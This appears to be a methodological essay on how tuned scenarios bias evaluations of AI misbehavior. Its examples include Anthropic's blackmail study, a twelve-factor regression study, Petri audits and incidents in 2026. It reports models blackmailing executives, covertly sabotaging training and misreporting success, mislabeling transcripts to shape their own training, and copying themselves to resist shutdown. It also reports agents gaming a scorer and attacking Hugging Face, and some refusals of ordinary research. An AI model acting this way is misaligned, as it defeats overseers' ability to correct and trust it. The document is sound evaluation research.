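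They also checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often be small.

Researchers can slip into double dipping without noticing. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they often alternate for months between preliminary looks at the data and preliminary tests, until they lose track of which came first. A scenario team that reads some transcripts, changes an email and reruns both arms can easily lose track in the same way.

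Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish two biases, the distortion of results and the selective reporting of accurate results. Their paper is about distortion, which independent data remove. Fresh runs of a tuned scenario do not correct selective reporting.

### Wording that depends on the threat

Suppose that versions of a scenario really differ in how the model responds to a threat. The table below uses invented numbers and divides the versions into four equally common kinds. The last two columns give the overall rate if the team includes the threat in half or three quarters of its test runs.

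| Kind of version | Rate with threat | Rate without threat | Overall rate, threat in half of runs | Overall rate, threat in three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On average, the threat doesn't change the rate. But it raises the rate in kind B, perhaps because an email in those versions makes the shutdown look unjust, and lowers it in kind C, perhaps because the threat makes the model suspicious.

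A team that always includes the threat and keeps the first version to reach 20% is equally likely to end up with a version of kind A or kind B. In kind B, the threat triples the rate. That effect is real, and ten thousand fresh runs would confirm it. The team would be wrong only if it concluded that threats generally make language models misbehave more.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers revise a scenario with a threat of discontinuation until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. The researchers should expect a drop even if the model has no general tendency to preserve itself, again because of regression to the mean. Nobody selected the version without the threat for producing misbehavior, so its rate should be closer to the ordinary one. A team can estimate how much of the drop comes from regression to the mean by making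 a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the company. If renaming the company halves the rate, the scenario is fragile, and a similar drop after removing the threat is weak evidence about the effect of threats.

A team can also tune without favoring either arm. In the table, a team that includes the threat in a random half of its runs and looks only at the overall rate will accept kinds A, B and C. The average rate across these kinds is 23% both with and without the threat, which correctly shows no effect. But this depends on the even split. If three quarters of the runs include the threat, kind C drops below 20%, the team keeps only A or B, and the full bias returns. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn of a related problem, that selecting voxels with a high total response to two stimuli can bias a comparison between the stimuli if there is more data for one than for the other.

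### The twelve-factor study

Järviniemi and colleagues took such precautions in their preregistered study at the UK AI Security Institute. Their first versions typically showed no unsanctioned behavior. They then tested each revision on randomly drawn combinations of features and randomly drawn language models, looking for changes that raised the average rate of such behavior. They did not tune on the one combination that seemed most likely to produce it.

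They varied 12 features, which they call factors. Six are strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that works out how to achieve its aims:

- whether the instructions give the AI a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the people around it want
- whether the AI faces replacement or a milder restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything
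- whether its written reasoning is private

The other six factors are instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date of the story, and the label under which the model writes its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a judgment call. The factors allow more than seven million combinations, and each run used one drawn at random.

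The 11 environments offered various opportunities for misconduct. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could discard a warning about an AI that had copied itself out of the company's systems. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models, and about 21% contained the unsanctioned act.

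They analyzed these with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of the act:

$$\Pr(\text{unsanctioned act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{12})}}$$

Here $b$ sets the base rate for a particular language model in a particular environment, and each $c$ is the contribution of one factor. Adding 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds, which turns 1% into about 2%, 33% into 50% or 96% into 98%. The log-odds scale is useful for tuned scenarios, where the rate may already be too high to rise much. In the blackmail study, removing the goal conflict lowered Claude Opus 4's rate only from 96% to 86%, but the odds fell from 24:1 to about 6:1.

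Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the strategic factors' share of the regression's fit by measuring how much these factors improved it on their own and when added to the non-strategic factors, then averaging the two gains. For example, if the strategic factors alone improved the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, the strategic factors would add 60 on their own and 50 when added to the others. Their average gain would be 55, or 55% of the total. The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether half is high or low. They also think they should have corrected for the number of parameters, which would probably have raised the strategic share slightly.

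The results about goals are easier to interpret. When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a large effect on a model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behavior, as expected, 92% of the time. Lucky wording in one scenario could not produce that pattern across so many models and environments. The effects of threats were less consistent, and the study tested them less thoroughly, varying the threat in only seven of the 11 environments.

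Whether sabotage would work made little difference to the models' behavior. In some runs, for example, the user was due to meet the recipient of an email later that day, so not sending the email would not have kept the information from the recipient. An agent that cares about consequences should lose interest in sabotage when it would not work. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that the models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the results of their actions. However, the clues about whether sabotage would work were often subtle, while the goal conflict sometimes took up several paragraphs, and it is not known how well the models understood the clues.

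The sampling was also uneven. Järviniemi and colleagues expected more misbehavior under certain conditions, so they gave the AI a goal in 89% of runs, a goal conflict in 75%, a threat in 75% and an act that would work in 85%. As in the last column of the table, revisions then tend to favor versions that succeed under the common conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the estimated rates too low under the rare conditions, though they don't consider it a major limitation. The bias would exaggerate the effects of having a goal and of whether the act works, so the finding that goals matter a great deal is less secure than the finding that whether the act works matters little.

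Goal conflict also seemed to affect more capable models more strongly, but much of this came from one environment. There, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as misbehavior. With a goal conflict, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out four environments with ambiguities like this, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, while the 92% figure barely changed.

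The regression assumes that a factor shifts the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are, so it can't detect a threat that has an effect only with certain wording. Järviniemi and colleagues looked briefly for such combinations, testing whether the usefulness of the act mattered more when a goal was present or oversight was absent, and found nothing significant. But the share of behavior that strategic factors explained differed greatly between environments, even between two with similar themes and structures, so the surrounding details seem to matter a lot.

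Random draws make comparisons within these environments fairer, but they don't make the environments typical of ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that their precautions "do not touch on ecological validity," meaning whether the results carry over to natural settings. They had revised the environments to bring out misbehavior, and a model might respond to such environments by playing a role.

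### The ablations in the blackmail study

In Anthropic's control version of the blackmail scenario, which had neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone in 100 runs. A model with a true rate of 3% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no blackmail in 100 runs, so the control rates were probably below 3%. Luck in choosing the version can't explain the difference between 0% in the control and 96% in the tuned version.

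Most of the models still blackmailed in some runs when only the threat remained, but removing the goal conflict affected them very differently. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to zero. Anthropic tested the goal conflict alone in another scenario, where a company claiming to be a rival asks for confidential blueprints. The emails guaranteed that the model would not be shut down or restricted, and leaking the blueprints would not have increased its influence at the company. Every model leaked them in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4's leak rate varied with its assigned goal, from 84% for individual autonomy to 2% for ethical principles.

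Anthropic concluded that threats and goal conflicts caused the misbehavior, without claiming that they were the only possible causes. That conclusion is well supported for the scenarios it tested but harder to extend to others. The team evidently revised the text with a threat present, and its revisions closed off the honest ways of stopping the executive. In the control version the model has no reason to stop him, so those revisions have little effect. The control shows that these models don't blackmail an executive merely because they know about his affair, but it can't establish how often threats lead to harm in offices where the model has other options.

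The arms also differed in more than one respect. For the versions without a threat, Anthropic added emails saying very clearly that the model would not be replaced. For the blackmail versions without a goal conflict, it removed the assigned goal and the clash with the company, and added an email saying that the replacement had exactly the same priorities. Explicit reassurance may lower the rate more than just leaving out the threat would. Without the reassurance, though, a model might infer a threat from the company's change of direction.

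Even a perfect ablation shows only which features of a scenario make a difference, not why. If self-preservation drives the blackmail, the model should stop blackmailing when the threat disappears. But it should also stop if it is merely continuing the story in the most natural way, because the story no longer leads to blackmail. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the plot just as tense but direct the threat at someone else. For example, the executive might be about to dismiss a popular colleague that afternoon, while the model reads the same emails about the executive's affair. If blackmail remained just as common, self-preservation would not be needed to explain it.

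Anthropic also tested whether adding instructions, such as not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, would reduce the harmful behavior. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking blueprints fell from 96% to 75%. Some of this drop may have come from changing a text that the researchers had selected for its high rate, rather than from what the instructions said. That would make the instructions look more effective than they were, so the finding that they failed to stop the behavior is more reliable than the size of the reduction.

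### Runs in which the model called the situation real

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in about 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being evaluated. Anthropic raised the possibility that the model is more dangerous when it believes a situation is real, so that artificial scenarios understate the risk, but cautioned that what the model wrote may not reflect what it believed.

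The split is a correlation, because Anthropic did not assign the verdicts. The model produced both the verdict and the decision about blackmail in the same run. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise researchers to use causal language only when they have manipulated the variable, since a third factor may cause both results.

An invented example shows how this could happen. The percentages imply that about 107 of the 500 runs contained the verdict "real" and 324 the verdict "evaluation." Suppose that in 105 of these 431 runs the model happened to become absorbed in the plot, and in the other 326 it did not. When absorbed, it calls the situation real 80% of the time and blackmails 70% of the time. Otherwise, the rates are 7% and 2%. The verdict itself has no influence on blackmail, so convincing this model that a situation was real would not change its behavior. These assumptions give a blackmail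 rate of about 55% for runs with the verdict "real" and 6% for the others, almost exactly what Anthropic observed.

Researchers would have to manipulate a model's belief about whether it is being evaluated to find out whether that belief matters. They might randomly vary how realistic the emails look while keeping the plot the same. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect of evaluation awareness on behavior with all 12 factors held constant, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way.

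The factors did influence evaluation awareness. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict increased the odds that a model would mention the possibility of a test, at most doubling them. This complicates ablations, because removing the goal conflict removes both a motive for misbehaving and a clue that the scenario is artificial. If a model misbehaves less when it suspects a test, the ablation will understate the effect of goal conflict.

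### An auditor told to find misalignment

Ablations are even harder to control when a language model writes the scenario as it goes. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, while an auditing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tools. The study tested for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. A judge flagged some transcripts, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms. The comparisons between conditions therefore rest mainly on how often the models refused to help.

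With ordinary research tasks, the auditor sometimes made a harmless task look objectionable because it had been instructed to find misalignment. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve students' homework problems instead of giving them educational guidance. The tested models sometimes refused to help with this task.

After the researchers removed this pressure from the auditor, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison measured refusals of ordinary work, so it can't show how much such pressure would raise a rate of blackmail or sabotage. But the homework example does show that changing the auditor's instructions can alter the task itself, so the two arms may differ in ways the researchers didn't intend.

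Removing the replacement threat made no difference to the overall refusal rate. In the versions without the threat, the research concerned a different AI model from the one under test. The researchers point out that the tested model could still have expected the other model to replace it, so the ablation may not have removed the threat completely.

The purpose of the research mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview refused safety-related tasks, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, much more often than ordinary research. But the researchers had designed the safety tasks to elicit unusual behavior, drawing on earlier interactions with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of the Opus preview. They had not chosen the ordinary tasks this way, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

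The auditor can also undo part of a conversation and try another approach, which it often does when the tested model refuses or seems to suspect a test. Each run can therefore contain its own small search. Counting only the last attempt would miss earlier refusals and suspicions, and counting a run as a refusal if any attempt produced one would make refusals look more common than they were in a typical attempt. The researchers therefore took separate measurements for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts.

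The researchers also saw refusals in two situations in their own work, outside any test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the study's scenarios, saying that it did not want to assist with research involving deception. It also refused to help alter transcripts so that models would report being in real use during tests, until a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. The Opus preview refused even with the explanation. These are only anecdotes, but the researchers had not tuned either situation to produce a refusal.

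## Testing on models and situations that did not shape the scenario

The two refusals that the UK researchers met in their own work are anecdotes, but nobody revised anything to produce them. A reader who can't reconstruct the search that led to a scenario can look for more evidence like this from language models, situations and real events that weren't used in the revisions. Such results may be weak for other reasons, but the revisions can't have inflated them.

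### The 2025 blackmail scenario on other models

Anthropic revised the blackmail scenario while testing it on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, then ran the same text on 14 other models. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which each model misbehaved. The first column of rates is for the full scenario, and the last is for the one with the confidential blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
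|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (shaped the scenario) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (shaped the scenario) | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
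| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In the full scenario, the five Claude models that did not help shape the text blackmailed in 58% of runs on average, and the nine models from other companies also averaged 58%. The two models that did help shape it averaged just over 91%. Part of the well-known 96% figure may therefore reflect tuning to those two models, so 58% is a better first estimate of the typical rate for models of that period in this scenario.

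Most of the effect carried over to other companies' models. If the scenario's wording had only exploited a quirk of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 should rarely have blackmailed anyone. Anthropic wrote that it would not necessarily have expected its results to transfer so well. Worrall and Mayo could both count this as a genuine test, because the other models could easily have ignored the affair and nobody had adjusted the text to prevent that.

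The result makes it unlikely that the blackmail comes from a quirk of Claude, but it doesn't show whether many models share a drive for self-preservation or the scenario's text leaves blackmail as the only way forward. The text does not force every model to blackmail, since GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick did so in at most 15% of runs. But Anthropic did not look for scenarios in which other companies' models misbehave and Claude doesn't, so a low rate here may only mean that Anthropic never revised the text with that model in mind.

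The leak rates are a good reason not to treat a model's blackmail rate as a measure of how misaligned it is. Qwen3-235B blackmailed in 9% of runs and leaked in 76%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed in 65% and leaked in 4%. Across the 16 models, blackmail rates in the full scenario correlate with leak rates at about 0.46, so blackmail rates account for only about a fifth of the variation in leaking.

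### How independent the models are

Fourteen models provide less evidence than fourteen independent tests. If the results of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them is worth about as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 14 models are worth about four. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two. The right value for the blackmail scenario is unclear, but it is probably not small, because companies train their models on much of the same text and then refine them in similar ways.

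Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report evidence from inside Anthropic that bears on this. They considered three explanations for the blackmail by the Claude 4 models. Two were that training had rewarded or encouraged the wrong behavior. They now think the third, a gap in safety training, is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude's safety training at the time was chat conversations, so it did not cover an agent with tools and an inbox. They think that in this situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

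Two kinds of experiment tested this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the agent had a name other than Claude. (In the blackmail scenario, the agent's name is Alex.) Training a model on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well significantly reduced misbehavior on the tests, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger training set of such stories and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

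If fiction about AI causes the behavior, every company whose training text includes it has the same problem, and agreement among their models is unsurprising. Results from the 14 models would then mostly reflect one shared cause, and testing a fifteenth would add little. However, the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from experiments with one company's models. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs might also weaken a real drive for self-preservation, so its success does not show that there was no such drive.

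Testing a model on a different behavior does not necessarily provide independent evidence either. *Pressure Reveals Character* scored 24 models on 37 behaviors and found that models that did well on one usually did well on others. A single common factor accounted for 60% of the variation. The paper notes that this could reflect a real common trait, or just developers applying similar training to every behavior. Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −0.11 on the common factor, so the factor accounted for only about 1% of its variation. A model's good record on honesty or privacy is therefore a poor guide to whether it would resist replacement, although 24 models are too few to be confident about the structure of 37 behaviors.

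### Scenarios from summer 2026

In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published a scenario whose most alarming result mostly did not recur in other models. They ran it with Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, simulates the people and computer systems that the tested model interacts with. The tested model is the main research agent on an AI company's fictional alignment project. The team plans a training run that will remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that the training would take away that model's ability to withdraw its consent, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post.

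In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the training program would load a stored file without checking it, so it planted a file of zeros for the program to load. The training finished normally but removed nothing. Gemini reported success without mentioning what it had done, then admitted it when the project lead asked directly.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. The table shows how many runs contained covert sabotage, and how many contained only disclosed interference, in which the model blocked or changed the training without permission but told the team. The last column gives results from a second scenario, in which the founder of a failed startup asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself.

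| Model | Covert sabotage | Disclosed interference | Tampering with the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
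| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Ten models never sabotaged the training covertly in 200 runs, though they interfered and disclosed it in 70 of them. Kimi's single covert act was to make an unauthorized backup. The claim that Gemini sometimes sabotages covertly holds as long as the transcripts are sound. A claim that current models in general sabotage research they object to would have to be about open interference, because almost all the covert sabotage came from Gemini.

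Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because they revised the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its details may suit those models. Gemini's high rate therefore may not mean that it is unusually deceptive. Other models may have low rates only because the researchers never found the version of the scenario that would work on them. Twenty runs are also too few for fine comparisons. A model that sabotages covertly in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no covert sabotage in 20 runs, and Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

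Claude Opus 4.5 never covertly sabotaged the training, even though the researchers had used it to develop the scenario. Revising a scenario against a model does not guarantee that the model will misbehave, and this result is some evidence that Opus 4.5 is harder to push into covert sabotage. The evidence would be better with a record of how much effort the researchers spent trying to elicit sabotage from each of the two models.

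The fraud scenario shows the opposite pattern. Lynch and colleagues did much of the revising against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, yet Opus 4.5 tampered with the records in only two runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 and Grok 4.3 in 19. Tuning to DeepSeek or Grok can't explain those high rates. The rates are evidence of harmful compliance, in that these models readily help a user hide evidence, but not of whether the models have goals of their own.

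Changing a scenario can also remove the behavior that made it interesting. In another scenario, Opus 4.5 finds that its company is exaggerating a safety result. When the company blocks the model's attempts to tell outsiders, it coaches a junior employee to tell them instead. Lynch and colleagues later counted how often models themselves sent confidential information out of the company, and Opus 4.5 did so in none of 20 runs. They say this is partly because they had revised the scenario. In earlier versions, the human intermediary played a more active part and Opus 4.5 disclosed information more often.

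Their best-controlled result comes from a simpler task. They gave language models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction for ethical reasons, and asked them to label whether Sonnet had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant." When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would be used to discourage the behavior, the figure fell to 3%. Only the stated consequence changed, which is good evidence that it caused the wrong labels.

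Other companies' models gave far fewer wrong labels under the first prompt, from 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14% for Kimi K2.6. But Lynch and colleagues chose refusals about AI welfare and mass surveillance because Claude models tend to care about these subjects. They did not look as hard for subjects that might influence Gemini or GPT, so the low rates do not show that those models label honestly in general.

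The effect was then tested in a different situation, where the Petri auditor had to label the model it had just audited after a long interaction instead of a single question. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 never did. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three gave a wrong label in 30 runs. Ten runs per model is a small sample, but both the errors and their disappearance were predicted from the earlier result. This is closer to what Worrall asks for than another high rate from the same prompt would be.

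### Low rates on a published scenario

Once researchers publish a scenario, it is much harder to use as evidence that later models are safe. Developers can train their models on similar scenarios, and the scenario and articles about it can end up in training data. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose pretraining had finished before the blackmail study came out, so the pretraining data could not have included the study or articles about it, but the data for models trained since then may include both.

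Kutasov and colleagues also tried the most direct fix. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused the unethical option. On three tests, including blackmail, the average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But misbehavior did not decrease on separate automated audits, which differed from the training scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

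Training of this kind weakens the evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model that is safe in general scores zero on the blackmail scenario 95% of the time, and an unsafe model does 5% of the time. A score of zero would favor safety by 19 to 1. If a developer has trained the unsafe model on similar scenarios, it might score zero 90% of the time. The ratio would fall to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the same score would provide almost no evidence of safety.

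Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had this kind of training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Its low blackmail rate may also depend partly on the model recognizing the test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

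For later models, Anthropic relied on training that looks much less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This reduced misbehavior on the three tests as much as training on look-alike scenarios did, with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better on the separate audits. The improvement is more convincing than a score of zero on the blackmail scenario, because the training and the tests had little in common.

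According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are more informative than Sonnet 4.5's because Anthropic did not train these models on similar scenarios. But they are not fully use-novel, because Anthropic compared training methods partly by how much they reduced blackmail on these tests. It therefore chose its methods knowing the test results, much as the Hamburg climate team chose its cloud settings knowing the past warming.

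In 2026, an informal replication ran a public version of the blackmail scenario on 22 models from nine developers and found the same split between companies that had apparently dealt with the problem and one that had not. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed in 0 to 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs, and in 73% when told not to jeopardize human safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 of its runs, so its 0% rate shows how it behaves when it recognizes a well-known test.

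DeepSeek's 94% is harder to discount than the zeros, because training against the scenario would have lowered the rate. Recognizing the test would also have lowered it, if recognition makes a model behave better. The high rate confirms that the 2025 result was not peculiar to that year's models, but it was measured in only one unusual situation.

A model can also score zero on a harmful behavior because it lacks the ability to carry it out. In the same replication, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never blackmailed anyone, but it leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs of the blueprint scenario and let the executive die in 11% of runs of the scenario with the canceled emergency alert. Testing only for blackmail would have made it look safe. To blackmail someone, a model must connect the affair with the replacement and write a credible threat, whereas it can leak documents just by answering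 an email.

### What changed when audits became more realistic

Researchers can also test a claim by revising a scenario toward a goal other than producing misbehavior. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) revised Petri audits to make them look more like real use. At each step, the auditor drafted four possible actions. A copy of the tested model criticized each draft, the auditor rewrote it twice, and the copy then chose the one that looked most like real use. Because the copy chose drafts for realism, a rise in misbehavior can't come from selecting for misbehavior, which is possible in the blackmail study.

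Realism was measured by showing the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. After the revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it 23% of the time, up from 14%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2% to 7%, and GPT-5.5, which had almost never picked the audit before (1%), now did so 6% of the time. All four models could still usually tell the audits from real conversations.

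The overall score for concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. In a variant of the experiment that scored each audit from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.23 to 0.36 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The increases fit Anthropic's 2025 suggestion that artificial scenarios may understate how often models misbehave, but the decrease for GPT-5.5 does not.

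The kind of misbehavior changed too. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 scored badly mostly because of drastic, unrequested acts, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organization instead. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused the openly harmful requests in the original audits, but in the realistic ones it went along with harm that seemed to be part of routine work, often after noticing the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't done.

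Anthropic's revisions to the blackmail scenario made the chief executive and the board unreachable. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that audits with a reachable human produce less drastic action, which is a reason to expect less blackmail in realistic offices, but they did not test the blackmail scenario itself. Their results also suggest that quieter misconduct, which dramatic scenarios leave out, might be more common in such offices.

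Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their realistic audit with longer audits that used a similar amount of computing and could try several approaches. The worst attempt from each longer audit contained more concerning behavior but was much less realistic on average. Any search for misbehavior involves this trade-off, so researchers should search more if they want to show that a misbehavior can occur, and spend the effort on realism if they want to know about ordinary use.

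The revisions for realism also changed what some audits tested. Other language models scored the audits for realism, concerning behavior, and how closely they kept to their original purpose. On that last measure, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 because its criticisms often pushed the auditor off topic. The changes in concerning behavior persisted in audits that had stayed on topic. The researchers did not check the scores for realism and concerning behavior against human judgments.

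According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, a separate study of Gemini agents found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges toward misbehavior cut measured sabotage to near zero. Because the study changed both, the result does not show how much realism contributes on its own.

### Incidents that nobody designed

Some of the best evidence that models can do harm outside a test comes from events that no researcher planned. In one, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. A human maintainer rejected the change. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing his decision.

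This incident supports the existence claim better than any constructed scenario, because nobody revised the maintainer's reply to provoke the agent. It is also fairly close to blackmail, since the agent used a person's reputation as leverage. But it does not support a claim about self-preservation, because the agent wanted the maintainer to accept its code, and rejecting a code change does not threaten the agent with shutdown. The cause of the attack is also uncertain without a full account of the agent's instructions. If its owner had told it to fight for its contributions, it may have been carrying out that instruction badly.

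Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario inspired by this event but added a shutdown order. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the files, it made a secret copy elsewhere. This looks like self-preservation, but the real incident can't confirm that part of the simulation because it had no shutdown order.

The second event was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another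 messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had not realized that the assigned software weakness could not be exploited. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate any flag without breaking in. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, although METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

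The attack is strong evidence that language models can, without being told to, coordinate an attack on a real company that they recognize as outside their task. It is also useful evidence about the cause, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and could see the plan develop from one message to the next. The agents were apparently aiming for a passing score.

That aim differs from self-preservation. METR found that some agents joined experiments that put their own task at risk to gather information for the group. An agent concerned only with its own result would have little reason to do this. This behavior is not a direct test of a drive to survive, since failing a benchmark task is different from facing replacement. But citing the attack as proof that AI systems fight to stay alive goes beyond the evidence.

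The number of agents is also a misleading measure of how much evidence there is about frequency. The 700 agents were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands, and that percentage is not the rate at which independent agents decide to attack companies. The attack is best counted as one event, because the agents read the same messages and often followed one another's instructions. If the correlation between their decisions was 0.9, then by the formula for correlated models, 700 agents are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

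It also doesn't show what would happen in ordinary use. The agents were taking a hacking test that many could not pass honestly, and OpenAI's network accidentally let them communicate. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot." That seems fair for a company that runs thousands of persistent agents on difficult technical tasks, but the attack is weaker evidence about an assistant that manages one person's email.

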